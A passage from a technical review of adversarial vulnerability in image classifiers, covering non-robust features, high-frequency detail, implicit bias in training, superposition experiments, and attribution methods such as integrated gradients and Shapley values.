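Robust features were useful with every method. Non-robust features worked about as well as robust ones for supervised learning on CIFAR-10, but much worse for the other methods. Li and colleagues also report that adversarial examples computed on networks trained with one method rarely fool networks trained with another. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, comparable to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in the training pictures to control the label.

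Non-robust features differ from a backdoor in that they predict the labels of ordinary, unaltered test pictures, whereas a backdoor pattern predicts the label only in pictures where someone has planted it. In this sense, non-robust features are properties of the photographs, even if only some training methods make a network use them.

The two-signal example shows how a feature can be highly informative about the label yet almost useless for another task. The faint inputs together identify the label in all but one case in 740. But a network trained to fill in a hidden faint input from the others would gain little by learning the label. Each faint input has a variance of 1.0009, of which only 0.0009 comes from the label, so even knowing the label perfectly would reduce the squared error by just 0.09%.

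The experiment has the same imbalance, because the pattern that matches the label is faint in the non-robust training pictures and most of the variation in pixel values comes from unrelated content or noise. A network that learns without labels will mainly represent that larger variation, and the linear classifier then has to find the faint pattern in the network's representation. Poor results show that these methods do not pick up faint patterns in such pictures, but not that the patterns are absent.

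Some of the usefulness also remained. The lowest CIFAR-10 ratio, 0.307, still implies better accuracy than guessing if the same method reaches at least 33% with the original pictures. "Real" in the title means useful across several training methods, which may be a good guide to what people would call meaningful but is a different property from predicting the label. The more important result is that perturbations failed to transfer between methods, which suggests that the choice of training objective helps determine which fragile patterns a network learns.

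### Fine detail in photographs

These patterns may consist of fine detail. The Fourier transform splits a picture into waves of different widths. Broad waves, or low spatial frequencies, carry large shapes and gradual changes in brightness, while narrow waves, or high frequencies, carry fine texture and sharp edges.

Networks can learn a great deal from detail that people barely notice. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures containing only their highest frequencies. The pictures looked uniformly grey to people, yet the networks reached 50% accuracy among a thousand classes. In *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*, Wang and colleagues (2020) also connected high frequencies with networks' accuracy on new pictures.

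Standard networks show a similar pattern of sensitivity. When Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns to test pictures, a standard network withstood low frequencies but not medium and high ones. Adversarial training made the network more resistant to medium and high frequencies but less resistant to low ones. For example, accuracy on pictures with simulated fog, which mainly affects low frequencies, fell from 85.7% to 55.3%.

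High frequency and non-robustness are still not the same thing. Goh split CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs into their main patterns of variation and measured each pattern separately. The high-frequency patterns were less robust to an L2 attack but also less useful for telling the classes apart, and no single pattern was both very useful and very fragile. Goh obtained useful non-robust features only by combining patterns, either by mixing a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one, as described earlier, or by adding up many fragile patterns, each with the sign that matched the label. The faint inputs in the two-signal example add up in the same way. Such sums may also explain how a deep network can reach 50% on nearly invisible detail although each component alone predicts little.

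### Errors that a robust network avoids

If standard networks rely on fine detail, that detail should sometimes mislead them on ordinary photographs. *Natural Jammers* looked for such cases in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially at an L2 budget of 1.

| | Robust network correct | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network correct | 33,071 | 5,002 |
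| Standard network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

The study focuses on the 2,140 pictures (4.28% of the total) that only the robust network classified correctly. It attributes the standard network's errors on them to "natural jammers", fine patterns that point to the wrong class. To test this, the team removed all waves with more than 50 cycles across the picture from these pictures. The standard network then classified 31.8% of them correctly.

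This recovery is hard to interpret because the team selected pictures that the standard network had misclassified, so its accuracy on them could only rise. Some of its errors must have been narrow, and almost any small change would correct some of those. The robust network's correct answers show that the pictures are not hopelessly ambiguous. Some recovery would therefore occur even if high frequencies had no special role.

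A control would measure how much of the recovery comes from selection. It could apply the same filter to pictures that one standard network gets wrong and another gets right, make random changes of the same size, or filter the 9,787 pictures that both networks missed. *Natural Jammers* reports none of these comparisons. It does report that the filter reduced accuracy to 85.1% on the pictures that both networks had classified correctly, a loss of about 4,900 correct answers, compared with a gain of about 680 among the selected pictures.

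Other results in the study suggest that selection matters. Cutting 2% from the edges and enlarging the rest to the original size moved 738 of the 2,140 pictures out of the group and 873 new ones in. Some left because the standard network now classified them correctly, and others because the robust network no longer did. The study calls this stability of the total a "substitution paradox" and takes it as evidence of a persistent property of networks and data. But similar flows in both directions would also be expected if many pictures lie close to a decision boundary. Painting over a 2% border also restored some correct answers, although it left the fine detail in the rest of the picture intact. The standard network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 0.517, which is consistent with many pictures lying near a boundary.

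The team's second test moved the high frequencies of a misclassified picture onto a picture that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the combined picture the misclassified picture's wrong label in only 0.17% of random pairs. When the team recombined a misclassified picture's own frequencies, the wrong label returned in 99.9% of cases, so the splitting did not account for the low rate. The team concludes that fine detail misleads a network only when it lines up with the rest of the picture, and calls this "spectral-spatial locking".

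A weak effect without any such alignment could give the same result. If the fine detail moves a score by 3 towards the wrong class, it changes the label on a picture whose correct class leads by 1, but not on one where it leads by 20. Both networks had classified the receiving pictures correctly, so the correct class probably had a large lead on many of them. Measuring the change in scores would detect an effect that counting changed labels would miss. The low rate does rule out a pattern that produces the same wrong label on almost any picture.

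The group also depends heavily on the networks chosen. When the architectures differed, the pictures shared by two groups typically made up less than 15% of the pictures in the two combined. The 4.28% therefore applies only to one pair of networks, and most of the pictures it counts do not mislead classifiers in general. The study makes a reasonable case that fine detail contributes to some errors on unmodified photographs, but without a control for selection it cannot establish how many.

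## From 2020: how training and overlapping representations create vulnerability

Adversarial training can produce a robust network with the same architecture as a standard one, so the architecture does not force ordinary training to produce a vulnerable network. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss by adjusting the weights in small steps, could in principle reach either a robust or a vulnerable network. From 2020, theorists asked why it reaches the vulnerable one in ordinary training. They call such a preference an implicit bias because nobody writes it into the loss. Later researchers looked for the cause inside the trained network, in the way it stores more features than it has dimensions.

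### Two networks that fit the same data

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example simple enough to check by hand. With 10,000 inputs, there are 10,000 training examples, and in each one a different input is 100 and all the others are zero. Half the examples are labelled +1 and half −1. The network has one hidden ReLU unit per example, and its score is the sum of the units for the +1 examples minus the sum of the units for the −1 examples.

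Suppose each unit multiplies its own input by 0.02 and subtracts 1. On its own example, the unit computes 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1. On every other example it computes −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. Each unit could instead multiply its input by 0.01 and subtract nothing, which gives the same scores on every training example. But an attacker can then take a +1 example and raise the 5,000 inputs that belong to −1 examples by 0.04 each. Their units output 0.0004 each, which together lowers the score by 2, from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2.8, compared with 100 for the example. In the first network, where each unit subtracts 1, the same 5,000 units stay at zero, and no perturbation shorter than 50 changes the answer.

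Training favours the fragile version because its weights are smaller. The usual loss never quite reaches zero, so after the network has classified every example correctly, gradient descent goes on enlarging the weights. Earlier theorems establish that their proportions then approach a solution of

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{for every training example } i$$

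where $N_\theta$ is the network's score. Strictly, the limit only has to satisfy the first-order (KKT) conditions of this problem and need not be the best solution. In the example, the squared weights and thresholds add up to about 20,000 for the robust network and 10,000 for the fragile one. For a linear classifier, small weights with a guaranteed score mean a large distance from the boundary. With a hidden layer, they can mean the opposite.

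The general theorem has these assumptions:

- The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units, and may have any width.
- Training uses the logistic or exponential loss with infinitely small steps, and reaches a point where it classifies every training example correctly.
- All $m$ training inputs have length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and each class makes up at least a fixed share $c$ of the examples.
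- The examples are few and nearly at right angles to each other: $m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$, where $p$ is the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between two of them.

Under these conditions, an attacker can change the network's classification of every training example with a single vector $z$, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, by subtracting it from the +1 examples and adding it to the −1 examples. The length of $z$ is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$. Yet there is a wide enough network that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ on the same examples.

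The vector depends only on the training set, so it fools every two-layer network that this kind of training could produce from that set, which is one reason adversarial examples transfer. This explains the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues found between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST only if the labels follow real patterns that make $\sum_i y_i x_i$ similar in both halves.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random inputs with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, far more than the theorem allows. A single small perturbation still changed the answer on every example whose score was close to the lowest, and these examples made up at least 92% of the training set. Networks with 100 and 8,000 hidden units were about equally vulnerable. The labels were assigned at random, so no feature of the inputs could have predicted the label of a new example, and the vulnerability came from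 the training procedure alone.

Photographs don't come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. For inputs of CIFAR-10's size, the theorem would allow at most 1,024 training examples, even if they were all exactly at right angles to each other. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and many of them resemble each other. An extension applies the limit only to the examples with the lowest score, rather than to the whole training set. Neither version covers pictures outside the training set.

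### Averaged features

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the result to new examples. It also concerns two-layer ReLU networks that satisfy the KKT conditions, but its data fall into clusters, each belonging to one class. The same bias leads the trained networks to classify new examples correctly and to fail under small Euclidean perturbations, although networks with perfect robust accuracy exist.

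*Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that, in a closely related setting, the weights of each hidden neuron become a weighted average of the useful features, whereas a robust network would keep the features separate.

Averaging features can make a network vulnerable to small perturbations. Suppose there are 100 features at right angles to each other, 50 for class +1 and 50 for class −1, and every example contains exactly one of them at strength 1. An averaging network adds up the features of each class and compares the totals, which are 1 and 0 for a +1 example. An attacker who lowers each +1 feature by 0.01 and raises each −1 feature by 0.01 brings both totals to 0.5, with a perturbation of length 0.1. If each feature instead had its own unit that ignored strengths below 0.5, the attacker would need a perturbation of length about 0.7. Both networks classify every unmodified example correctly,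 and the averaging network needs only two units.

### Dense mixtures in the weights

The earliest of these results, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, follows gradient descent through training from a random start. It uses a more realistic model of pictures, called sparse coding, in which each input combines a few features from a long list:

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are the features, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are non-zero, and $\xi$ is noise. Each feature counts toward one of two classes, with a weight $w^\star_j$ of similar size for all features, and the label is the sign of $\sum_j w^\star_j z_j$.

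The theorems assume that the entries of $z$ are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, that $k$ is less than about $\sqrt d$, and that the noise is random, though its norm may be larger than the signal's. The network has one hidden layer with slightly more ReLU neurons than features. Its output weights are fixed, and its thresholds increase on a set schedule instead of being learned. The training set must be large, but the result for ordinary training also holds with unlimited data and a penalty on large weights, which rules out overfitting as the cause of the vulnerability.

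Under these assumptions, ordinary training brings the error on new examples close to zero, while a small perturbation brings the error close to 100%. The reason lies in the weights. A typical successful neuron ends up as

$$w \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j} w^\star_{j'}M_{j'}$$

up to constants. The first term is the feature that the neuron should detect. The sum is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, a trace of every other feature with the sign of its vote.

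With $d = 10{,}000$, $k = 25$ and the constants set to 1, each trace has a weight of 0.0025. An ordinary input of length 1 contains 25 features at a strength of 0.2, and their traces mostly cancel, so the mixture changes the neuron's input by only about 0.0025. A perturbation that contains all 10,000 features, each with the sign that matches its trace, changes the neuron's input by 0.25 per unit of length, a hundred times as much. This ratio is $\sqrt d$, the same as between aligned and random changes to a linear score. Ordinary inputs never contain all the features at once, so the mixture hardly affects test accuracy.

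The mixture builds up because gradient descent takes small steps, each moving the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average. The sum of all features, each signed according to the label it indicates, always correlates with the label in this way, so a little of it enters every neuron. It does almost no harm on the training examples, so training does little to remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the mixture builds up even if training starts from pure features. Its direction comes from the data rather than the random starting weights, so the same perturbation also fools networks from other training runs.

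Adversarial training removes the mixture by supplying inputs on which it does harm, a process Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification. In their theorem, this changes only a vanishing share of the weights, and the network keeps most of what it had learned. The perturbation that defeats the ordinary network is only slightly smaller, in its dependence on $k$, than the limit the purified network is proven to withstand, so the proven gap in robustness is small.

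On CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li compared a ResNet-34 before and after adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, yet most neurons' weights stayed close to their earlier direction. This fits the theorem, but adversarial training started from the ordinary network's weights, which alone tends to keep the two networks similar. Comparing networks trained from separate random starts would be a harder test, but nobody yet knows how to match their neurons.

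The same model also qualifies the linearity explanation. Without noise, a linear classifier gets every example right, but a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt d$ (0.01 in the numerical example) is enough to fool it. A network with thresholds can ignore weak signals and withstand perturbations up to roughly $1/\sqrt k$ (0.2). Nonlinearity makes robustness possible here, but ordinary training does not take full advantage of it.

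Dense mixtures fit the non-robust features account in one respect. The signed sum of all features predicts the label, and a small perturbation reverses it, so it meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature. Allen-Zhu and Li say their theorem supports that account. But in the two-signal example, a classifier has to give up accuracy to become robust. Here a robust network is just as accurate, so the fragile direction that gradient descent learns isn't necessary for accuracy.

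### Superposition and interference

In sparse coding with features at right angles, the overlap arises in the weights. Features themselves can also overlap when a layer represents more of them than it has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper on the internal workings of neural networks.

The starting point is a common hypothesis that a network represents each feature as a direction in a layer's activity. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, then the layer's activity is

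$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

A layer with 512 dimensions can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. If a network stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The ImageNet classifier ResNet-18, for instance, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. Superposition works because most features are absent from most pictures, so only a few are active at once.

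The network reads feature $j$ by measuring how far the activity points along $v_j$. Substituting the sum for $h$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = \sum_i a_i\,v_j^\top v_i = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

since $v_j^\top v_j = 1$. The reading is the feature's own activation plus a sum called interference, in which every other active feature counts in proportion to its overlap with $v_j$.

Suppose a layer stores 1,000 features, each overlapping with feature $j$ by 0.04 in one direction or the other. In an ordinary picture, ten other features are active at strength 1. Their contributions of ±0.04 typically add up to about 0.13, and the network can suppress this by subtracting 0.3 from every reading. Now let an attacker change any feature's activation by at most 0.04. Changing feature $j$ itself adds only 0.04 to its reading. But about 500 features overlap with it positively, and raising all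 of them adds

$$500 \times 0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.8$$

After the subtraction, the network still reads feature $j$ at 0.5, although the feature is absent from the picture. The change looks like noise because it consists of faint traces of hundreds of features that share only their overlap with $v_j$.

These are the same sums as in the linear account, with overlaps in place of weights. They also depend on how one measures the perturbation. If the limit were on the total Euclidean length of the changes, using the 500 overlapping features would move the reading only about a third further than changing feature $j$ alone. The advantage of using the overlapping features grows as the layer becomes more crowded.

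### Experiments that change the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether more superposition makes a network more vulnerable. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

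Here $W$ holds the feature directions and $b$ the offsets that suppress weak readings. The network stores only a few features when all of them are always active, but more than 20, with interference between them, when they are rarely active. Gorton and Lewis therefore controlled superposition by changing how often features were active. They trained 30 networks and attacked each with a perturbation 10% as long as the average input, chosen to worsen the reconstruction.

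Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 when the attack targeted single features. The arrangement of the overlaps also mattered. In the one exception to the trend, vulnerability dropped when features shared dimensions in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A ReLU can separate such a pair because activating one feature gives the other a negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero.

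The experiment changes the data along with the superposition, which makes it harder to tell whether superposition causes the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make a network less vulnerable, because fewer units are active. They also ran the experiment in reverse, keeping the data fixed and training on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs. The resulting robust networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the robust network they examined, the average interference between features was about half that in its standard counterpart.

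Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier or measure it directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure it indirectly in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity from a long list of candidate features while using only a few at a time. More superposition should make the reconstruction less accurate. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of standard networks, and accuracy improved as the perturbations allowed in training grew larger.

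Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for this other than reduced superposition, but there is at least one other candidate. A robust network responds less to fine detail, so its activity may vary in fewer ways, which would make it easier to reconstruct regardless of how the network arranges its features.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active in perturbed and unperturbed pictures. In the last of the four stages they examined, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if attackers exploit interference between many features. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, raised it only to 128. One-step attacks often fool standard networks too, so a large rise does not seem necessary for success. Also, because the autoencoders learned from ordinary pictures, they may need more features to describe any unusual activity.

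### Predicting the perturbation from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, moved from reconstruction to classification. Their artificial task has $k$ classes, and every input is a piece of evidence, between 0 and 1, for one of them. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence. They can therefore recompute the correct answer after a perturbation and count an attack as successful only if the correct answer stays the same.

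The network compresses the inputs into $m$ dimensions, fewer than there are classes, and computes the class scores from those:

$$h = W_e x, \qquad s_c = w_c^\top h$$

The vector $w_c$ is the direction along which the network reads class $c$. To move an input from class $j$ to class $t$, an attacker wants to increase $s_t - s_j$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by $(w_t-w_j)^\top W_e\,\delta$, so the best perturbation of a given Euclidean length is

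$$\delta \propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_j)$$

In this task, the network represents the evidence for each class along nearly the same direction it uses to read out that class. The change in evidence for class $c$ given by the formula is therefore proportional to $w_c^\top(w_t-w_j)$.

With three classes in two dimensions, let $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (0,1)$, and consider an attack from class 1 to class 2. If $w_3$ points halfway between the other two, its dot product with $w_2 - w_1$ is zero, and the attacker does not change the evidence for class 3. If instead $w_3 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the product is −1.41, compared with −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2. The attacker should change the evidence for class 3 the most, even though the attack is meant to turn class 1 into class 2.

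Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in ten and 0.92 for 90 in 30, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears, because in a linear network the formula is the input gradient of the score difference, which gradient-based attacks follow whether or not the features overlap. The formula describes how overlaps shape an attack, but the match does not show that they make it possible.

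Removing the overlap is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it arranged the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. They then varied how crowded the classes were. The table gives accuracy under attack, measured against the original labels.

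| Size of the narrow layer | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The added difficulty of having more classes cannot explain most of the decline. A network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% of its answers right, while one with eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1% right.

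### When attacks transfer

Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so the best perturbation stays the same too. Two networks with the same pattern of overlaps should therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which pieces of evidence tended to occur together in the training data. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starts and compared all 45 pairs. The similarity figures are correlations between the networks' patterns of overlap, for six classes in two dimensions.

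| Evidence in the training data | Similarity of overlaps | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Linked in a ring, so neighbouring classes occur together | 0.92 | 98% |

Features that often occur together interfere more often, so training favors arrangements in which their overlap does little harm. When features are strongly correlated, few arrangements work well, and separate training runs end up with nearly the same one. When features are independent, many arrangements work equally well, so each network has its own weaknesses. Adversarial perturbations then behave like Nakkiran's bugs, which don't transfer between networks, even though every network learned the same task.

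### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

For their tests on real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They predicted from the overlaps alone how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of all the other classes. They then compared the predictions with the effects of real perturbations of up to 2/255. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The accuracy figures come from a separate comparison with the same widths.

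| Dimensions before the scores | Average overlap of classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Correct, unmodified | Correct, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The prediction works well when the layer is narrow and poorly when it is wide. The same trend appeared on three other image datasets and with two other architectures, including ResNet-50. The trend follows partly from the algebra, since an attack that can change the layer's activity in only two dimensions has few ways to raise one class's score above another's.

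The last column matters more for the question of cause. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap to a fifth, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Of the pictures the network had classified correctly, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack with two dimensions and about 15% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues cite this result as evidence that low capacity does not cause the vulnerability. It is equally evidence that overlap between the *class* directions does not cause it in these transformers. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, and the experiment did not control that overlap.

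Networks can also develop a bottleneck when their architecture doesn't include one. In a transformer without a narrow layer, strengthening the penalty on large weights reduced the network's activity from about 29 effective dimensions to six and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation measures how predictable the attacks were, not how often they succeeded, so this result does not show that the penalty made the network less robust.

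Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but explicitly do not claim that it is necessary. The artificial task supports their claim, because overlap alone determined whether attacks on it could succeed. For the transformers, the evidence is that interference shapes the side effects of an attack. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they cannot measure how much it contributes in real networks.

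### Features that robust training drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding features rather than rearranging them. Using Gorton and Lewis's toy network, which has 100 features, Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while the standard network dropped none at two of those levels. The robust network needed less superposition because it had fewer features to store.

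The result is clean partly because the design makes a different one unlikely. The attack could change the input by 10% of its average length, which comes almost entirely from the 30 strong features. At the highest sparsity, this allows a change of about 0.95, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker could overwhelm any faint feature. Losing a faint feature also adds 900 times less squared error than losing a strong one, so dropping the faint features barely increases the error.

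The toy network also has no labels, so its faint features are not "useful" in the MIT team's sense of predicting a class. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting only approximates that definition. The experiment makes it plausible that robust training reduces superposition by discarding fragile features, but the evidence comes from a single preprint and was not tested on an image classifier.

### Rival cause or mechanism

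Superposition and non-robust features can each make a classifier vulnerable without the other, so whether the two accounts compete depends on where the vulnerability comes from. In the two-signal example it comes from the data, since a linear classifier that reads the faint inputs directly is vulnerable even though it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap. Stevinson and colleagues' task shows vulnerability that comes from the network, because a wide enough layer allows a classifier without adversarial examples on the same data.

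Stevinson and colleagues think their account differs from the MIT one because, in theirs, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. The MIT definition can cover this case, since it counts any function of the picture as a feature, including a network's reading of feature $j$ with all its interference. That reading predicts the label on ordinary pictures, and an attacker can reverse it. But it then has the same structure as the mixtures Goh described, with a useful part that is hard to change and a fragile part that may predict nothing.

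The relabelling experiments help to separate the two possibilities. Gorton and Lewis propose that networks learn real classes from mislabelled, perturbed pictures because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with each other. This explanation works only if the overlaps between features follow the data. A new network could learn something useful about real cats from a perturbation towards "cat" that contains traces of fur and whiskers, but not from one made of traces of wheels and windows that happen to overlap with "cat" in another network. The MIT networks learned to recognise ordinary pictures, so if interference was involved, at least some of the overlaps must have followed the data.

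Superposition is most plausibly one way a network comes to depend on fragile patterns, and sometimes a source of fragility in its own right, but it is unlikely to be the only one. The standard WideResNet-28-10, which loses all its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, computes its ten class scores from 640 numbers, more than enough to keep the ten classes at right angles. If overlap causes its vulnerability, the overlap must be between features that nobody has yet identified. A direct test would reduce that overlap in a trained classifier without changing the training images, and measure whether robust accuracy rises.

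## From 2013: methods for crediting a decision to its inputs

If classifiers use faint patterns as well as visible objects, anyone judging a particular decision will want to know which it relied on. Attribution methods try to determine this by dividing the credit for a classifier's output among its inputs. For images, researchers usually display the result as a saliency map, in which brighter pixels received more credit.

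"Which inputs drove the decision?" can mean at least three things:

- Sensitivity: which small change to the inputs would alter the score most?
- Division of credit: how does the present score divide among the inputs?
- Removal: what would the classifier answer if some of the content were missing or different?

Suppose a classifier computes the score $10a + b$ and outputs "yes" when the score exceeds 5. With $a = 1$ and $b = 100$, the score is 110. The score is ten times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$, but $b$ contributes 100 of the 110 points. Setting either input alone to zero still gives "yes". A sensitivity map would mislead someone who wanted to know how much each input contributed to the score.

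### Input gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced a map that measures sensitivity. In a linear classifier, the size of each weight shows how much the score depends on that pixel. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so they approximated its score $S_c$ for class $c$ by a linear function around the picture $I_0$ and used the slope:

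$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{k}\,|w_{ijk}|$$

The brightness $M_{ij}$ of a pixel in the map is the largest absolute slope across its red, green and blue values. The whole map takes one gradient calculation.

Simonyan and colleagues describe the bright pixels in a saliency map as those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". Attackers also look for small pixel changes that have a large effect on the output. The fast gradient sign method uses the signs of the loss gradient, while a saliency map uses the sizes of the score gradient. Simonyan and colleagues also expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, which is a separate claim about what networks learn.

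They used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, although the network had been trained without object locations. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The maps therefore carry some information about location. But the procedure also used colour to extend each map's bright region to the rest of the object, so the result does not depend on the maps alone.

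A gradient can be a poor measure of credit when the score levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which correctly describes the effect of small changes but gives the input no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1.

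### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

A simple way to turn slopes into points is to multiply each one by the value of its input:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate still fails where the score is flat, because the slope there is zero.

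Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids this by collecting slopes along a whole path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a picture meant to contain no evidence, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual picture $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that the input has moved:

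$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 evenly spaced points usually approximate the integral well enough.

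The result satisfies an axiom called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The credits that integrated gradients assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. The method also satisfies implementation invariance, which means that inputs get the same credits in two networks that compute the same function in different ways. An input that never affects the output gets zero credit. If a score is a weighted sum of two networks' scores, its credits are the same weighted sum of the two networks' credits.

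Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they could not find a convincing experiment. One common test deletes the pixels with the most credit and checks whether the score drops, but it may drop only because the network has never seen such a damaged picture. Another measures how much credit falls inside a box people have drawn around the object, but a network may legitimately use the surroundings, as when leaves help identify a butterfly. The axioms avoid both problems, although they do not guarantee that the credits answer a user's question.

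The choice of baseline also matters, since the credits account only for the difference in score from it. If the baseline is black, the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is zero for every black pixel, so the black pixels of a black cat get no credit. A baseline should have a score near zero, but Sundararajan and colleagues warn that this is not enough. An adversarially perturbed microscope picture could score zero for "elephant", but if it were the baseline, the credits would partly reflect the perturbation. They recommend a baseline with no signal and note that noise could serve as well as black. Both look empty to people, but a standard network may respond to noise in ways that people do not.

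### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a classifier, the method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the score when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ are present, the credit of input $i$ is

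$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\Big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley values are complete, like integrated gradients, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1. Shapley values are computed by changing the inputs from their baseline values one at a time and averaging over both orders. The output stays at 0 until the second input changes, so that input gets all the credit. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one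 result over the other is somewhat subjective.

Computing exact Shapley values for pictures is infeasible. A 100 × 100 greyscale picture has 10,000 inputs, which can be added in 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Practical methods therefore sample orders or use other approximations.

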